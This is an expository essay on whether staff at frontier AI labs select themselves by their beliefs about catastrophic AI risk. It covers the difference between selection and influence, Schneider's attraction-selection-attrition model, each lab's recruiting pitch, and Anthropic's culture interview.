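# Self-selection into frontier AI labs by beliefs about AI risk

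## What does it mean for lab staff to select themselves by their beliefs about risk?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and do research tasks without a separate program for each. The five companies usually counted as frontier labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, uses the term for the same five. People who work at these companies often judge the dangers of AI differently from outsiders, possibly because they already differed when they joined. If people who expect AI to transform the world apply to the companies that build it, and skeptics take jobs elsewhere, a lab's staff will hold unusual views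 even if nobody there has ever changed their mind.

In this debate, catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. The term excludes most of what people dislike about AI, such as lost jobs, faked videos and cheating in schools. A risk estimate is the probability a person assigns to such a catastrophe, usually as a percentage. AI researchers informally call it "p(doom)".

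A researcher's estimate of AI risk means little unless we know what question the researcher was asked. Some surveyors have asked how likely it is that AI's long-run effect will be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. Others have asked only about extinction or permanent disempowerment that results from human inability to control AI, which would seem to exclude a war that people deliberately fight with AI weapons. Still others have asked whether the future will be worth far less than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Someone could think this last outcome is likely and still expect nobody to die, so the same person can consistently give a different number for each question. Many researchers probably have no number in mind until a surveyor asks for one.

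### Selection and influence

In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) imagine a boy, Ian, who jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Ian might have jumped because Joey's example inspired him, which is influence. Or the two might have become friends because both already liked jumping off bridges, which is selection. An observer would see both friends jump in either case, and could tell the explanations apart only if someone held Joey back. Ian would then be less likely to jump if the cause were influence, but would jump anyway if it were selection.

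Selection changes the average belief among a lab's staff through who applies, whom the lab hires and who stays, without anyone changing their mind. Influence is any change in a person's beliefs caused by working at the lab, whether through evidence, colleagues or incentives. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed brought up all of these. Academics in the sample were more sceptical than lab staff that AI could improve itself at explosive speed, and some lab staff attributed this partly to selection, since "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. A former lab researcher pointed instead to the evidence people get from seeing first-hand, year after year, that predicted obstacles fall away. Current staff described colleagues and leaders who encourage talk about such scenarios. More sceptical interviewees mentioned incentives, since labs answer to investors and gain by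 promising a lot.

Suppose outsiders put the chance of catastrophe at 5% on average and a lab's current staff put it at 15%. If those same staff averaged 12% before they joined, and the outsiders' average has not changed, selection accounts for 7 of the 10 points. The other 3 points are change since joining, which counts as influence only if the same people would have stayed at 12% in a different job. They might have changed anyway, because striking news about AI can affect people inside and outside the labs in much the same way. Shalizi and Thomas include a similar case, in which Ian and Joey both jump because the bridge is collapsing under them. The 12% reflects departures as well as hiring, because it averages only over people who are still at the lab.

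In practice, researchers usually cannot measure these quantities. Shalizi and Thomas proved that, without strong assumptions, observation alone cannot separate influence from selection on an unrecorded trait. Roughly, they reason that Joey's past behaviour carries information about his own hidden taste for thrills and, because people befriend others like themselves, about his friend Ian's. Ian's taste for thrills affects what he does next, so Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no effect on him. Their proof concerns friendships, but the same problem arises with employers. A general readiness to believe in technological upheaval could lead someone to join a lab and also raise her risk estimate later, wherever she worked. Knowing her estimate on the day she joined would help a good deal but would not remove the problem, because two people who start with the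 same estimate may be disposed to change it in different directions.

A self-selected group isn't necessarily wrong. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) considered why researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most mental tasks, expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. They might be overoptimistic about their own projects, or close enough to the work to see what others could not yet see. Or people who expected AGI soon might have been more likely to enter the field, which Grace noted would produce a difference even if everyone were reasonable and equally well informed. She found it hard to imagine that selection played no part, but the pattern of predictions fitted all three explanations about equally well.

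Selection does change how much weight the group's agreement deserves. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by Grace's research group AI Impacts, treats a person's forecast as a mixture of knowledge and other things, such as general optimism. If optimism draws people into a field, its experts will predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people who had learned the same facts. The argument applies only to the extent that forecasts rest on personal judgement, as forecasts about AI mostly do.

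### How an employer comes to hold people of one kind

The best-known account of sorting at work is the attraction-selection-attrition model of Benjamin Schneider, an organisational psychologist. He set it out most famously in a 1987 article, "The People Make the Place", where he argued that behaviour in organisations depends more on the people in them than on structure, technology and surroundings, which most of his colleagues emphasised at the time. In *People Management in Work Organizations*, Schneider (2020) restated the idea that what an organisation is depends on who is drawn to it, whom it picks and who stays. He thinks the merger of Chrysler and Mercedes failed because the two companies had different kinds of people.

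*Some Differences Make a Difference* (Jackson, Brett and colleagues, 1991) gives a clear account of the steps, all of which rest on people's tendency to like others who resemble them. Attraction comes before any contact with a recruiter, when people seek out organisations whose members they believe to be like themselves. A frontier lab gives them a lot of evidence about this. Anthropic, for example, has written that it was founded on the belief that AI's impact might rival that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and might start within a decade, and that it was not confident this would go well. It conceded that this view may sound grandiose. Readers who agree will probably look for work elsewhere, while those who have worried about the same thing for years will see likely colleagues there.

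The employer then chooses whom to hire. Schneider called this stage "selection", but that word here covers the whole process, so "hiring" is clearer. Current members screen newcomers and tend to favour people like themselves. At a lab, a researcher who thinks hard about catastrophe may prefer applicants who do too, and may see indifference to the subject as a lack of seriousness. A narrow pool of candidates also makes staff more alike, even before any interviews. Jackson and colleagues expected management teams that promote from within to be more uniform for this reason, and a lab that recruited mostly from its employees' friends could become more uniform in the same way.

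Attrition here means the departure of people who turn out not to fit. Newcomers and the lab learn more about each other after hiring, and a mismatch that the interviews missed creates pressure to leave. An engineer who finds the talk of extinction tiresome might resign from one lab, and a safety researcher who thinks management reckless might resign from another. Attrition is differential when departure rates depend on belief, and the beliefs that make people more likely to leave can vary from company to company. High turnover alone is not evidence of differential attrition. Jackson and colleagues point out that everyone in a mixed group may be uncomfortable and leave at equal rates, which would not make the remaining staff any more alike.

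The three stages form a loop, because the people who remain are the ones the next applicants see. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) describes the result as movement towards psychological uniformity.

Schneider's model fits beliefs about AI risk only loosely, because it was about personality, interests and values. A forecast about AI is none of these, although, like a value, it can shape what a person thinks is worth doing. Forecasts also change more easily than personalities, so differences in what people believe when they join may not last. And people may sort by occupation more than by employer. *ASA theory* (Billsberry, 2004) studied 621 applicants to British utility companies and found no sign that they preferred firms sharing their values, after accounting for the kind of work they wanted. If AI is similar, much of the sorting might happen when people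 decide to work on large AI models at all, before they choose between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Three beliefs on which people may sort

"Beliefs about AI risk" covers at least three questions: how soon AI will be very powerful, how dangerous it will be, and whether joining a lab makes the outcome better or worse.

Timing and danger are linked, since someone who expects AI to remain weak has little reason to fear it and not much reason to join a company whose purpose is to build the powerful kind. If only very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, then a person's risk estimate for some period is a product of two probabilities:

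risk estimate = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives)

Two researchers might agree that powerful AI, if it arrives in the next twenty years, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in that period. If the first thinks it has an 80% chance of arriving by then and the second thinks 10%, the first should estimate the overall risk at 8% and the second at 1%. A lab that attracted people only because they expected powerful AI soon would therefore have staff who seem much more worried than people who doubt it will arrive soon, even though none of the staff applied out of fear.

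The interviews by Field and colleagues fit this picture. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI that does AI research, while several academics saw major obstacles. Those who expressed little concern about such systems were largely academics, and their reasons were often technical, such as limits on computing power or data. Their lack of concern came more from doubt that such systems would be built than from confidence that they would be harmless. The sample included seven current lab employees and nine academics, none randomly chosen, so the interviews can illustrate the link but not measure it.

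People can also expect powerful AI soon and believe it will go very well. Accelerationists, who think faster development is good and that caution does more harm than good, have a strong reason to apply to a lab.

Worry about AI risk does not settle whether someone should work at a frontier lab, because equally worried people can disagree about whether joining helps. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI safety, for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains the move and discusses more generally whether people focused on AI safety should work at frontier labs. Someone who joins mainly to make advanced AI less dangerous has to believe that the good they do inside outweighs any help they give to a dangerous race to build it, and someone just as worried who believes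 the opposite will stay out.

| Powerful AI soon? | Very dangerous? | Does joining help? | Where the person is likely to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A lab, as a safety-motivated recruit |
| Yes | Yes | No | Independent safety research or campaigning |
| Yes | No | Yes | A lab, perhaps as an accelerationist |
| No | No | Hardly matters | A university or another industry |

The table simplifies people's motives, as many join a lab for the salary or the interesting problems. But it suggests that the people with the highest risk estimates do not necessarily work at the labs.

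### Why there are several gaps

The insider-outsider gap is the difference in average belief between lab staff and a named comparison group outside the labs. Its sign can depend on which group is chosen. Suppose again, for illustration, that staff average 15%, academics 5% and independent safety researchers 30%. The staff average is then 10 points above that of academics and 15 points below that of safety researchers. Sorting on timing would help produce the gap with academics. Sorting on whether joining helps would help produce the gap with safety researchers, if the most frightened people are the most likely to refuse to join.

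Even a large and careful survey may not provide a sample made up only of outsiders. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Lab employees publish in those venues too, so the average for such a group includes some insiders.

Lab staff are hard to compare with the general public because the two groups may mean different things when they say they are "worried" about AI. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, the most common fear about AI was job loss, which 64% held. If a member of the public is very worried about AI and a lab researcher is only fairly worried, we can't tell from their answers which of them thinks extinction is more likely.

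People outside the labs are self-selected too. If academics who expect powerful AI soon keep leaving for the labs, universities will become more sceptical on average and the labs less so. AI Impacts made a similar point about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but judged that most of the distortion is in the insiders' forecasts, because the group left behind is much larger.

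## What have the labs told recruits about the dangers of AI?

Before people apply to a frontier lab, they usually know something about why its founders started it and what they think could go wrong. This is the attraction stage of Schneider's model, and it can sort people by belief only if the labs describe themselves differently. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all warned publicly that AI could be catastrophic, while Meta's leaders mostly dismissed the idea. Not all of the founders who gave these warnings made them part of their recruiting.

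### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written in his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In 2011, in written answers to the blogger Alexander Kruel, he ranked AI as the biggest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. When Kruel asked for the probability that badly made AI would cause human extinction, Legg replied that it might be 5% or 50% for the period just after human-level AI, and that he doubted anyone had a good estimate.

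Hassabis seems to have left no equally clear statement from before 2010. His early pitch was about science. DeepMind would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders reportedly secured an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. In 2023 Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

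A researcher who accepted DeepMind's pitch in 2012 had to think that trying to build general intelligence was sensible, which few academics did then. So the pitch probably selected quite strongly for beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive, or at least about whether it was possible. It gave recruits much less reason to select themselves by their beliefs about danger. A neuroscientist could join to do good neuroscience without ever having thought about extinction, while someone else might join because they had read Legg's thesis. Google DeepMind now describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and the word "responsibly" seems unlikely to deter anyone from taking a job there.

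### OpenAI

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk had already called AI the "biggest existential threat" (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2015). In an email to Musk that May, made public years later in litigation, Altman reasoned that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so someone other than Google had better do it first. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015.

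The public announcement was milder. OpenAI (2015) wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do if people built or used it incorrectly. Most of the rest was about freedom. OpenAI said that it would be a non-profit, that its researchers would publish their work and share any patents with the world, and that AI should be an extension of individual human wills. The founders hoped that this was what mattered most to "the best in the field". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes OpenAI's website as calling for AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The copy of the announcement that OpenAI now publishes does not include the word "safely".

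This would have appealed to people who feared that a single company would control powerful AI, but it might have alarmed those who mainly feared that nobody could control it, since publishing everything also helps careless developers. On an early mission page, OpenAI already said it expected to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private when there were safety concerns. In a January 2016 email to Musk and others, which OpenAI published in 2024, research director Ilya Sutskever argued that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was still right in the short term, and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Sutskever plainly saw openness as a way to hire people, though it may also have been a sincere ideal.

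By 2018 the pitch put more emphasis on danger. In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to affect the outcome, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Worried readers who accept that argument have a reason to apply, while those who reject it learn that OpenAI intends to build the thing they fear. Readers who think AGI is a fantasy will probably find the document a bit strange.

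In 2019, when OpenAI created a profit-making arm to raise money, its co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *The OpenAI Mission*. It compared AGI to a hyper-effective company, which can do a lot of good or a lot of harm. It warned that AGI could pursue goals its operator had specified wrongly, that malicious people could subvert it, and that the economy could grow out of control without improving anyone's life. It then invited readers who wanted to work on this to apply for a job. Most of the jobs were not about preventing disaster, though. Jack Clark (2018), who worked on policy at OpenAI, told a US House committee that much of the lab's research was about pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities, and he listed safety as one contribution among several.

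OpenAI has since given fewer warnings. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the company's promise to assist rivals and a cap on shareholders' returns, which was meant to remove the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not repeat the promise to stop and assist, although he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also called the company's earlier concern about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, a "misplaced worry". These principles suit an applicant who expects powerful AI soon, thinks it will mostly be good and wants everyone to have it. A very worried applicant could still find things to like in less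 prominent passages, such as the remarks on engineered pathogens and technical alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend).

OpenAI's best-known change of wording, the removal of "safely" from its mission statement, matters less for recruiting than it seems to. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the mission in nine annual tax filings. The filings for 2022 and 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the 2024 filing was the first without any reference to safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, took it as a signal that profit now ranked above safety. But the new wording is almost the same as the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter, which did not contain "safely" either, and far more applicants will have read the Charter than a tax return.

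### The split that created Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The usual story, that they left over safety, seems largely right. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of them added that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had personal conflicts.

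A fuller account of the quarrel, by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin in the *Wall Street Journal* (republished by To Vima), traces it to a San Francisco group house in 2016. Brockman argued there that the makers of AI should tell all Americans what was coming, while Amodei thought it better to tell the government first. In 2017 Brockman suggested raising money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. The two sides also had a long fight about power and credit, including who could work on the language models and who reported to whom. Amodei was angry that Brockman and Altman had left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

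Kevin Roose of *The Atlantic* interviewed more than 150 people and described some of the same events. According to Long Yue's summary of Roose's account for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Amodei objected in a December 2017 email that the plan to sell AGI would worsen an arms race. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roose that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. When OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei also insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI, because an acquisition was the most likely way to carry out the Charter's promise to assist a safer project.

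According to To Vima, Amodei wrote a memo in his last weeks at OpenAI about two kinds of AI company. "Market" companies try to improve the world by building and selling useful products. "Public-good" companies do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Within weeks the Amodeis and nearly a dozen colleagues had left. Their departure sorted staff between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it affected Anthropic far more, because the group was a modest share of OpenAI's staff and almost all of Anthropic's.

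### Anthropic's pitch

The founding story shaped the first rounds of hiring. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, Nolan reports, and many from effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence to work out how their giving can help others most. Effective altruists came to see AI as a grave danger that hardly anyone was working on. This is the clearest case of a frontier lab drawing its staff from people who already feared catastrophe. It is less clear how much the story itself attracted them, because the founders belonged to the same circles as many of the recruits. Daniela Amodei, for example, had married Holden Karnofsky, who founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism and who sat on OpenAI's board. Some early staff presumably came because they knew the founders, and would have come regardless of the mission statement.

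Anthropic still warns applicants on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that AI could pose "unprecedented risks to humanity" if things go badly, and bring unprecedented benefits if they go well. It calls itself a safety-first company and hopes to start a "race to the top", in which AI developers have to compete to build the safest and most secure systems. The reasoning is roughly that customers want reliable products, so a company that sells them successfully will put pressure on its rivals to catch up. This works only if Anthropic's models are good enough to compete, so the argument depends on the same premise as OpenAI's Charter, that a developer needs to be near the frontier to make it safer.

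That premise probably drives away some of the people who are most afraid, because they think one more competitor makes the race faster. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Those researchers are unlikely to apply to Anthropic, even though its pitch is the gloomiest of any lab's.

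Some benefits also look designed for a particular sort of person. Anthropic offers to match employees' donations of their equity one for one, up to a quarter of their grant. This is worth a good deal to someone who plans to give most of their money away, as many effective altruists do.

Other parts of Anthropic's pitch to recruits have little to do with belief. About half of its technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning, according to its careers page, and it encourages applicants to lead with independent research or open-source work. According to Contrary Research, Dario Amodei described a focus in November 2024 on senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and the small field of AI safety can hardly have supplied them all. Its early cohorts probably held much more uniform beliefs than its recent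 ones.

Anthropic's legal purpose does not mention catastrophe in any of the versions below, so it would not help an applicant tell the company apart from a much less worried one. In the 2021 version that Willison (2026) quotes, the purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replace this with "the long term benefit of humanity", and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, keeps nearly the same phrase. The prospectus does warn investors elsewhere about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down the danger to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. The prospectus may give candidates a calmer picture than the careers page does.

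### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence that June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It is not usually counted among the five frontier labs, but its pitch to recruits centers on safety more than any other lab's. The founders announced that the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its staff would be free of management overhead and product cycles. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever told an interviewer that he meant "safe" in the sense of nuclear safety rather than content moderation.

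The announcement was also a job advertisement. Recruits had to believe that superintelligence was within reach, that making it safe was an engineering problem, and that a small team shielded from commercial pressure could solve it. The job would have had little appeal for anyone who expected AI to stay weak for decades, or who thought that nobody should attempt superintelligence yet.

### Meta and xAI

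Facebook, now Meta, set up its AI research lab in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks that modern AI runs on. LeCun offered researchers working conditions close to those in academia, with open publication and freely shared code. He also ridiculed the idea that AI would wipe out humanity. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In 2024 he was more careful, and said only that nothing the field would work on in the next year came close to posing existential risks.

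LeCun was not much of an accelerationist, because he doubted that the large language models his rivals were building would ever reach human-level intelligence. His lack of fear came partly from scepticism about timing, like that of the academics Field and colleagues interviewed. Researchers who found talk of extinction silly would have felt at home in his lab, while those motivated by safety would have seen little reason to join. Many others must have come for the freedom to publish, without thinking about the risk at all.

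In mid-2025 Zuckerberg changed Meta's pitch to recruits. He put Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made him chief AI officer. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta would bring a personal version of it to everyone. He promised recruits more computing power per researcher than any competitor could offer, and Meta reportedly offered some of them more than $100 million in pay. He acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

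Within a few months, Meta went from doubting that very powerful AI was near to promoting itself as a place to build it, without becoming especially worried about its dangers. People who joined under LeCun and people who joined under Wang may differ a lot in how soon they expect superintelligence, but not much in how dangerous they think it is. Very large pay offers probably also weaken sorting by belief, because they tempt people of every opinion.

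Musk's warnings about AI differ from xAI's pitch. He had been calling AI an existential threat for years before he started the company. In March 2023 he signed an open letter demanding a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and incorporated xAI the same month. When he presented the company that July, he said its mission was to understand the true nature of the universe. His theory of safety was that an AI with enough curiosity would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting.

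xAI mainly advertised speed. In 2024 it boasted of building Colossus, a giant computing cluster in Memphis, in 122 days, and its job advertisements stressed a small team and engineering excellence. This would attract engineers who like to build large things quickly, whatever they think about the risk of human extinction from AI. A few recruits may share Musk's fears and trust him more than they trust his rivals. I suspect that people's opinions of Musk affect whether they apply to xAI more than their opinions of AI do.

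### Have any labs recruited accelerationists?

No frontier lab seems to have appealed openly to accelerationists the way Anthropic appeals to people who fear catastrophe. Meta and xAI come closest, but being proud of building quickly does not imply believing that caution does more harm than good. Altman's 2026 principles are optimistic, but he wrote that OpenAI should err on the side of caution when uncertain.

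The clearest examples are smaller firms. Three former researchers at the forecasting group Epoch AI founded Mechanize in 2025 to build training environments for AI agents, with the aim of automating all work. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many lab researchers off the record, discussed the company with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. She gave its message as "We're going to automate and replace all human labour", and said such provocations are a high-status move in Silicon Valley, where "doomer" has become the lowest-status label a person can have. Sun thinks this affects where talent goes, because impressionable young people avoid careful work that their peers look down on. She thinks technical safety research is less affected, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI.

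Some influential people in AI told Sun that they did not mind whether humans stayed in charge, or even preferred that AI take over. She did not think this belief was common inside the labs. Her impressions come from private conversations, so they cannot show how many accelerationists work at any given company.

A lab that doesn't pitch itself to accelerationists may still employ many of them. People who fear AI need a reason to help build it, and a safety mission gives them one. Accelerationists already want to build it and can be happy at any lab that makes rapid progress, including Anthropic. Advertising for them would bring a lab few extra recruits, and it would alarm regulators, customers and the lab's own safety researchers. Pitches about risk should therefore draw worried people to particular labs, while unworried people spread out across labs according to pay, location and the quality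 of the work.

### What founders believed before they had a lab

Dated statements show that several founders had their fears before they started their companies, so those fears did not originate in the job or its marketing. Dario Amodei raised his objections in 2017, and before that, while working at Google, he was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about accidents with AI systems.

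| Founder | Lab and founding year | Earlier evidence of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | DeepMind, 2010 | Doctoral thesis, 2008 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI, December 2015 | Blog post, February 2015 |
| Elon Musk | xAI, 2023 | Public remarks, before December 2015 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic, 2021 | Paper on AI accidents, 2016 |
| Jack Clark | Anthropic, 2021 | Testimony to Congress, April 2018 |
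| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Post on OpenAI's mission, 2019 |

The evidence is stronger for Legg and Altman, who each wrote about threats to humanity's existence before his lab existed and before he had worked at another. Amodei, Clark and Sutskever made their statements before founding their own labs, but they were already employed at Google or OpenAI, and their jobs there may have influenced them. Clark told Congress about keeping increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable, which someone could want without expecting a catastrophe.

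None of this shows what the staff believed. Even if a founder started a company out of fear of AI, later employees may have joined for the salary.

### Do mission statements sort anyone?

A sceptic could reply that all this is publicity, that every lab says it wants to benefit humanity, that nobody takes a job because of a slogan, and that candidates can read a careers page the night before an interview and repeat it. The vagueness of the official missions supports this view, and so does the way Amodei came to OpenAI. He turned down an approach from Brockman when OpenAI launched. Its mission was the same in 2016, when, according to To Vima, the talent of the people who had joined changed his mind.

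But publicity can affect who joins a lab even when it is insincere. Sutskever's email shows that OpenAI's leaders valued openness partly for its effect on recruiting, and such advertising works if the right candidates believe it. An article on the news site The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk did Anthropic little harm for five years and helped set it apart from its competitors. The article also reports that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned that September over his own safety concerns. His resignation suggests that the reputation had mattered to him.

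Amodei's fight over the Microsoft deal is better evidence that a mission document can matter to staff. The promise to assist a rival could have been expensive to keep, and he treated it as binding on OpenAI. But he and Coxon are only two people, and both are famous for having left, whereas reporters would not write about employees who ignored the mission and stayed.

The strongest group evidence is still the background of Anthropic's early staff, but friendships could explain who joined just as well as the mission could. To tell which mattered, a researcher might check whether, among people with offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI, similar pay and no friends at either company, those who feared catastrophe more chose Anthropic. No lab appears to have published anything like this. The interviews in which labs ask candidates about their motives don't help, because they include only people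 who have already applied.

The labs' pitches have not sorted worriers into one lab and optimists into another. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes an Axios report based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. Employees at both companies feared that unreleased systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely. Some researchers were confident that people would always be able to control AI, while others wanted to halt all new training. The two staffs could still differ on average, since anonymous interviews don't measure how common each view is. Changes in the pitches may also have brought people with different views into the same lab. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2018 for its promise to stop and assist could now work with someone who joined in 2026 to put AI in as many hands as possible.

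## How do labs screen applicants for their views?

Anthropic is the only frontier lab known to give every applicant a separate interview about values. Daniela Amodei, its president, has said that this "culture interview" has existed since the company was founded. The interview belongs to the hiring stage of Schneider's model. It clearly keeps some people out, but there is much less evidence that those who pass are more afraid of catastrophe than those who fail.

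### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic first asks applicants about their motives on the application form. In May 2025, the form asked for 200 to 400 words on "Why Anthropic?", which the company wanted candidates to write without help from AI (Fortune, 2025). A 45-minute culture interview comes later. Everyone has to take it, whatever their role or seniority, according to IGotAnOffer, a firm that sells interview practice.

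The interviewer may know nothing about the candidate's field. Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's interviews, explains that someone from marketing might score an engineer, and that a low score rules out a candidate who has passed every technical round. Nick Lewis, who runs recruiting for Anthropic's sales and other customer-facing teams, says interviewers need at least 30 days at the company and several stages of training.

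The best-known question is how applicants would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. Axios' *Scoop* reported in August 2026 that an interviewer had asked one applicant this. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee told Axios that Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them, which could explain the difference. Two former employees said the stock question was not always part of the interview. Candidates were reporting it by 2025 on Blind, a site where people discuss employers anonymously, so Anthropic seems to have added it as its shares were becoming very valuable.

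Interviewers also ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. The *Anthropic Culture Guide*, which the coaching company Exponent sells to applicants, lists other likely questions, such as whether the candidate has any criticisms of Anthropic's direction or has ever gone out of their way to uphold a principle. Interviewers may spend several minutes on follow-ups to a single answer.

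Lewis told SignalFire, a venture capital firm, that Anthropic is "comfortable turning away even top-tier talent" when people don't care deeply about its mission and values. SignalFire's admiring article, *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), does not report how many strong candidates the company has rejected for this reason. A recruiter has reason to make the claim even if such cases are rare, because it flatters everyone who is hired. SignalFire reports that 88% of people offered technical jobs accepted, as did 95% of those offered jobs in sales and similar work. Since so few people decline, most of the sorting must happen before Anthropic makes an offer.

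### The other labs

Almost nothing is publicly known about how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI screen applicants for their beliefs about risk. OpenAI presumably asks people why they want to work there, as most employers do, but no public account shows it rejecting anyone over their views on catastrophic AI risk.

According to Huxiu, Google now lets candidates use its Gemini model in technical interviews and assesses how well they work with it, while Anthropic bans AI from every round. Google's approach might favour people who like using AI, but they could hold any opinion about whether AI could kill everyone. This is Google's general policy, and DeepMind may interview its researchers differently.

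Meta is better known for its offers to recruits than for how it screens them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes heavy spending to attract researchers, several of whom soon left, to Alexandr Wang's division. A company bidding for a famous researcher can hardly reject them over a philosophical disagreement. Such researchers told Axios that they care a lot about computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Nobody seems to have described an xAI interview that dealt with risk.

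The other labs may still screen for belief. A manager hiring for a safety team at any of them would probably ask what the applicant thinks could go wrong with AI, and would hesitate over someone who thought the subject was silly. But only one interview is documented, and so little is known about four of the companies that nobody can say how much of any difference in belief between their staffs comes from interviewing.

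### What does the interview select for?

The best evidence that Anthropic's interviewers select for belief in catastrophic risk is the account of a researcher who failed an interview there in 2025. The researcher talked about concrete, present dangers, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, and the interviewer seemed to find these worries superficial. Huxiu takes this to mean that Anthropic wants people who think about more fundamental dangers. If that is right, rejections like this would raise the average risk estimate among those who pass. But the researcher could only guess at the reason for the rejection. The interviewer also kept interrupting when answers stopped adding anything new, so poor answers may have mattered as much as the choice of topic.

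Most of the known screening questions don't require an opinion about extinction. Daniela Amodei has said she likes to ask candidates what unusual beliefs they hold and when they stuck to one in an uncomfortable situation. According to Huxiu, she cares less about the belief itself than about whether the person can defend it under pressure. Someone who once reported their boss for fraud could answer very well without having thought about AI. In a talk at Stanford, she described the people Anthropic hires as curious, smart, eager to learn and wanting to be helpful, none of which is a view about AI risk (transcript in McDowell, 2026).

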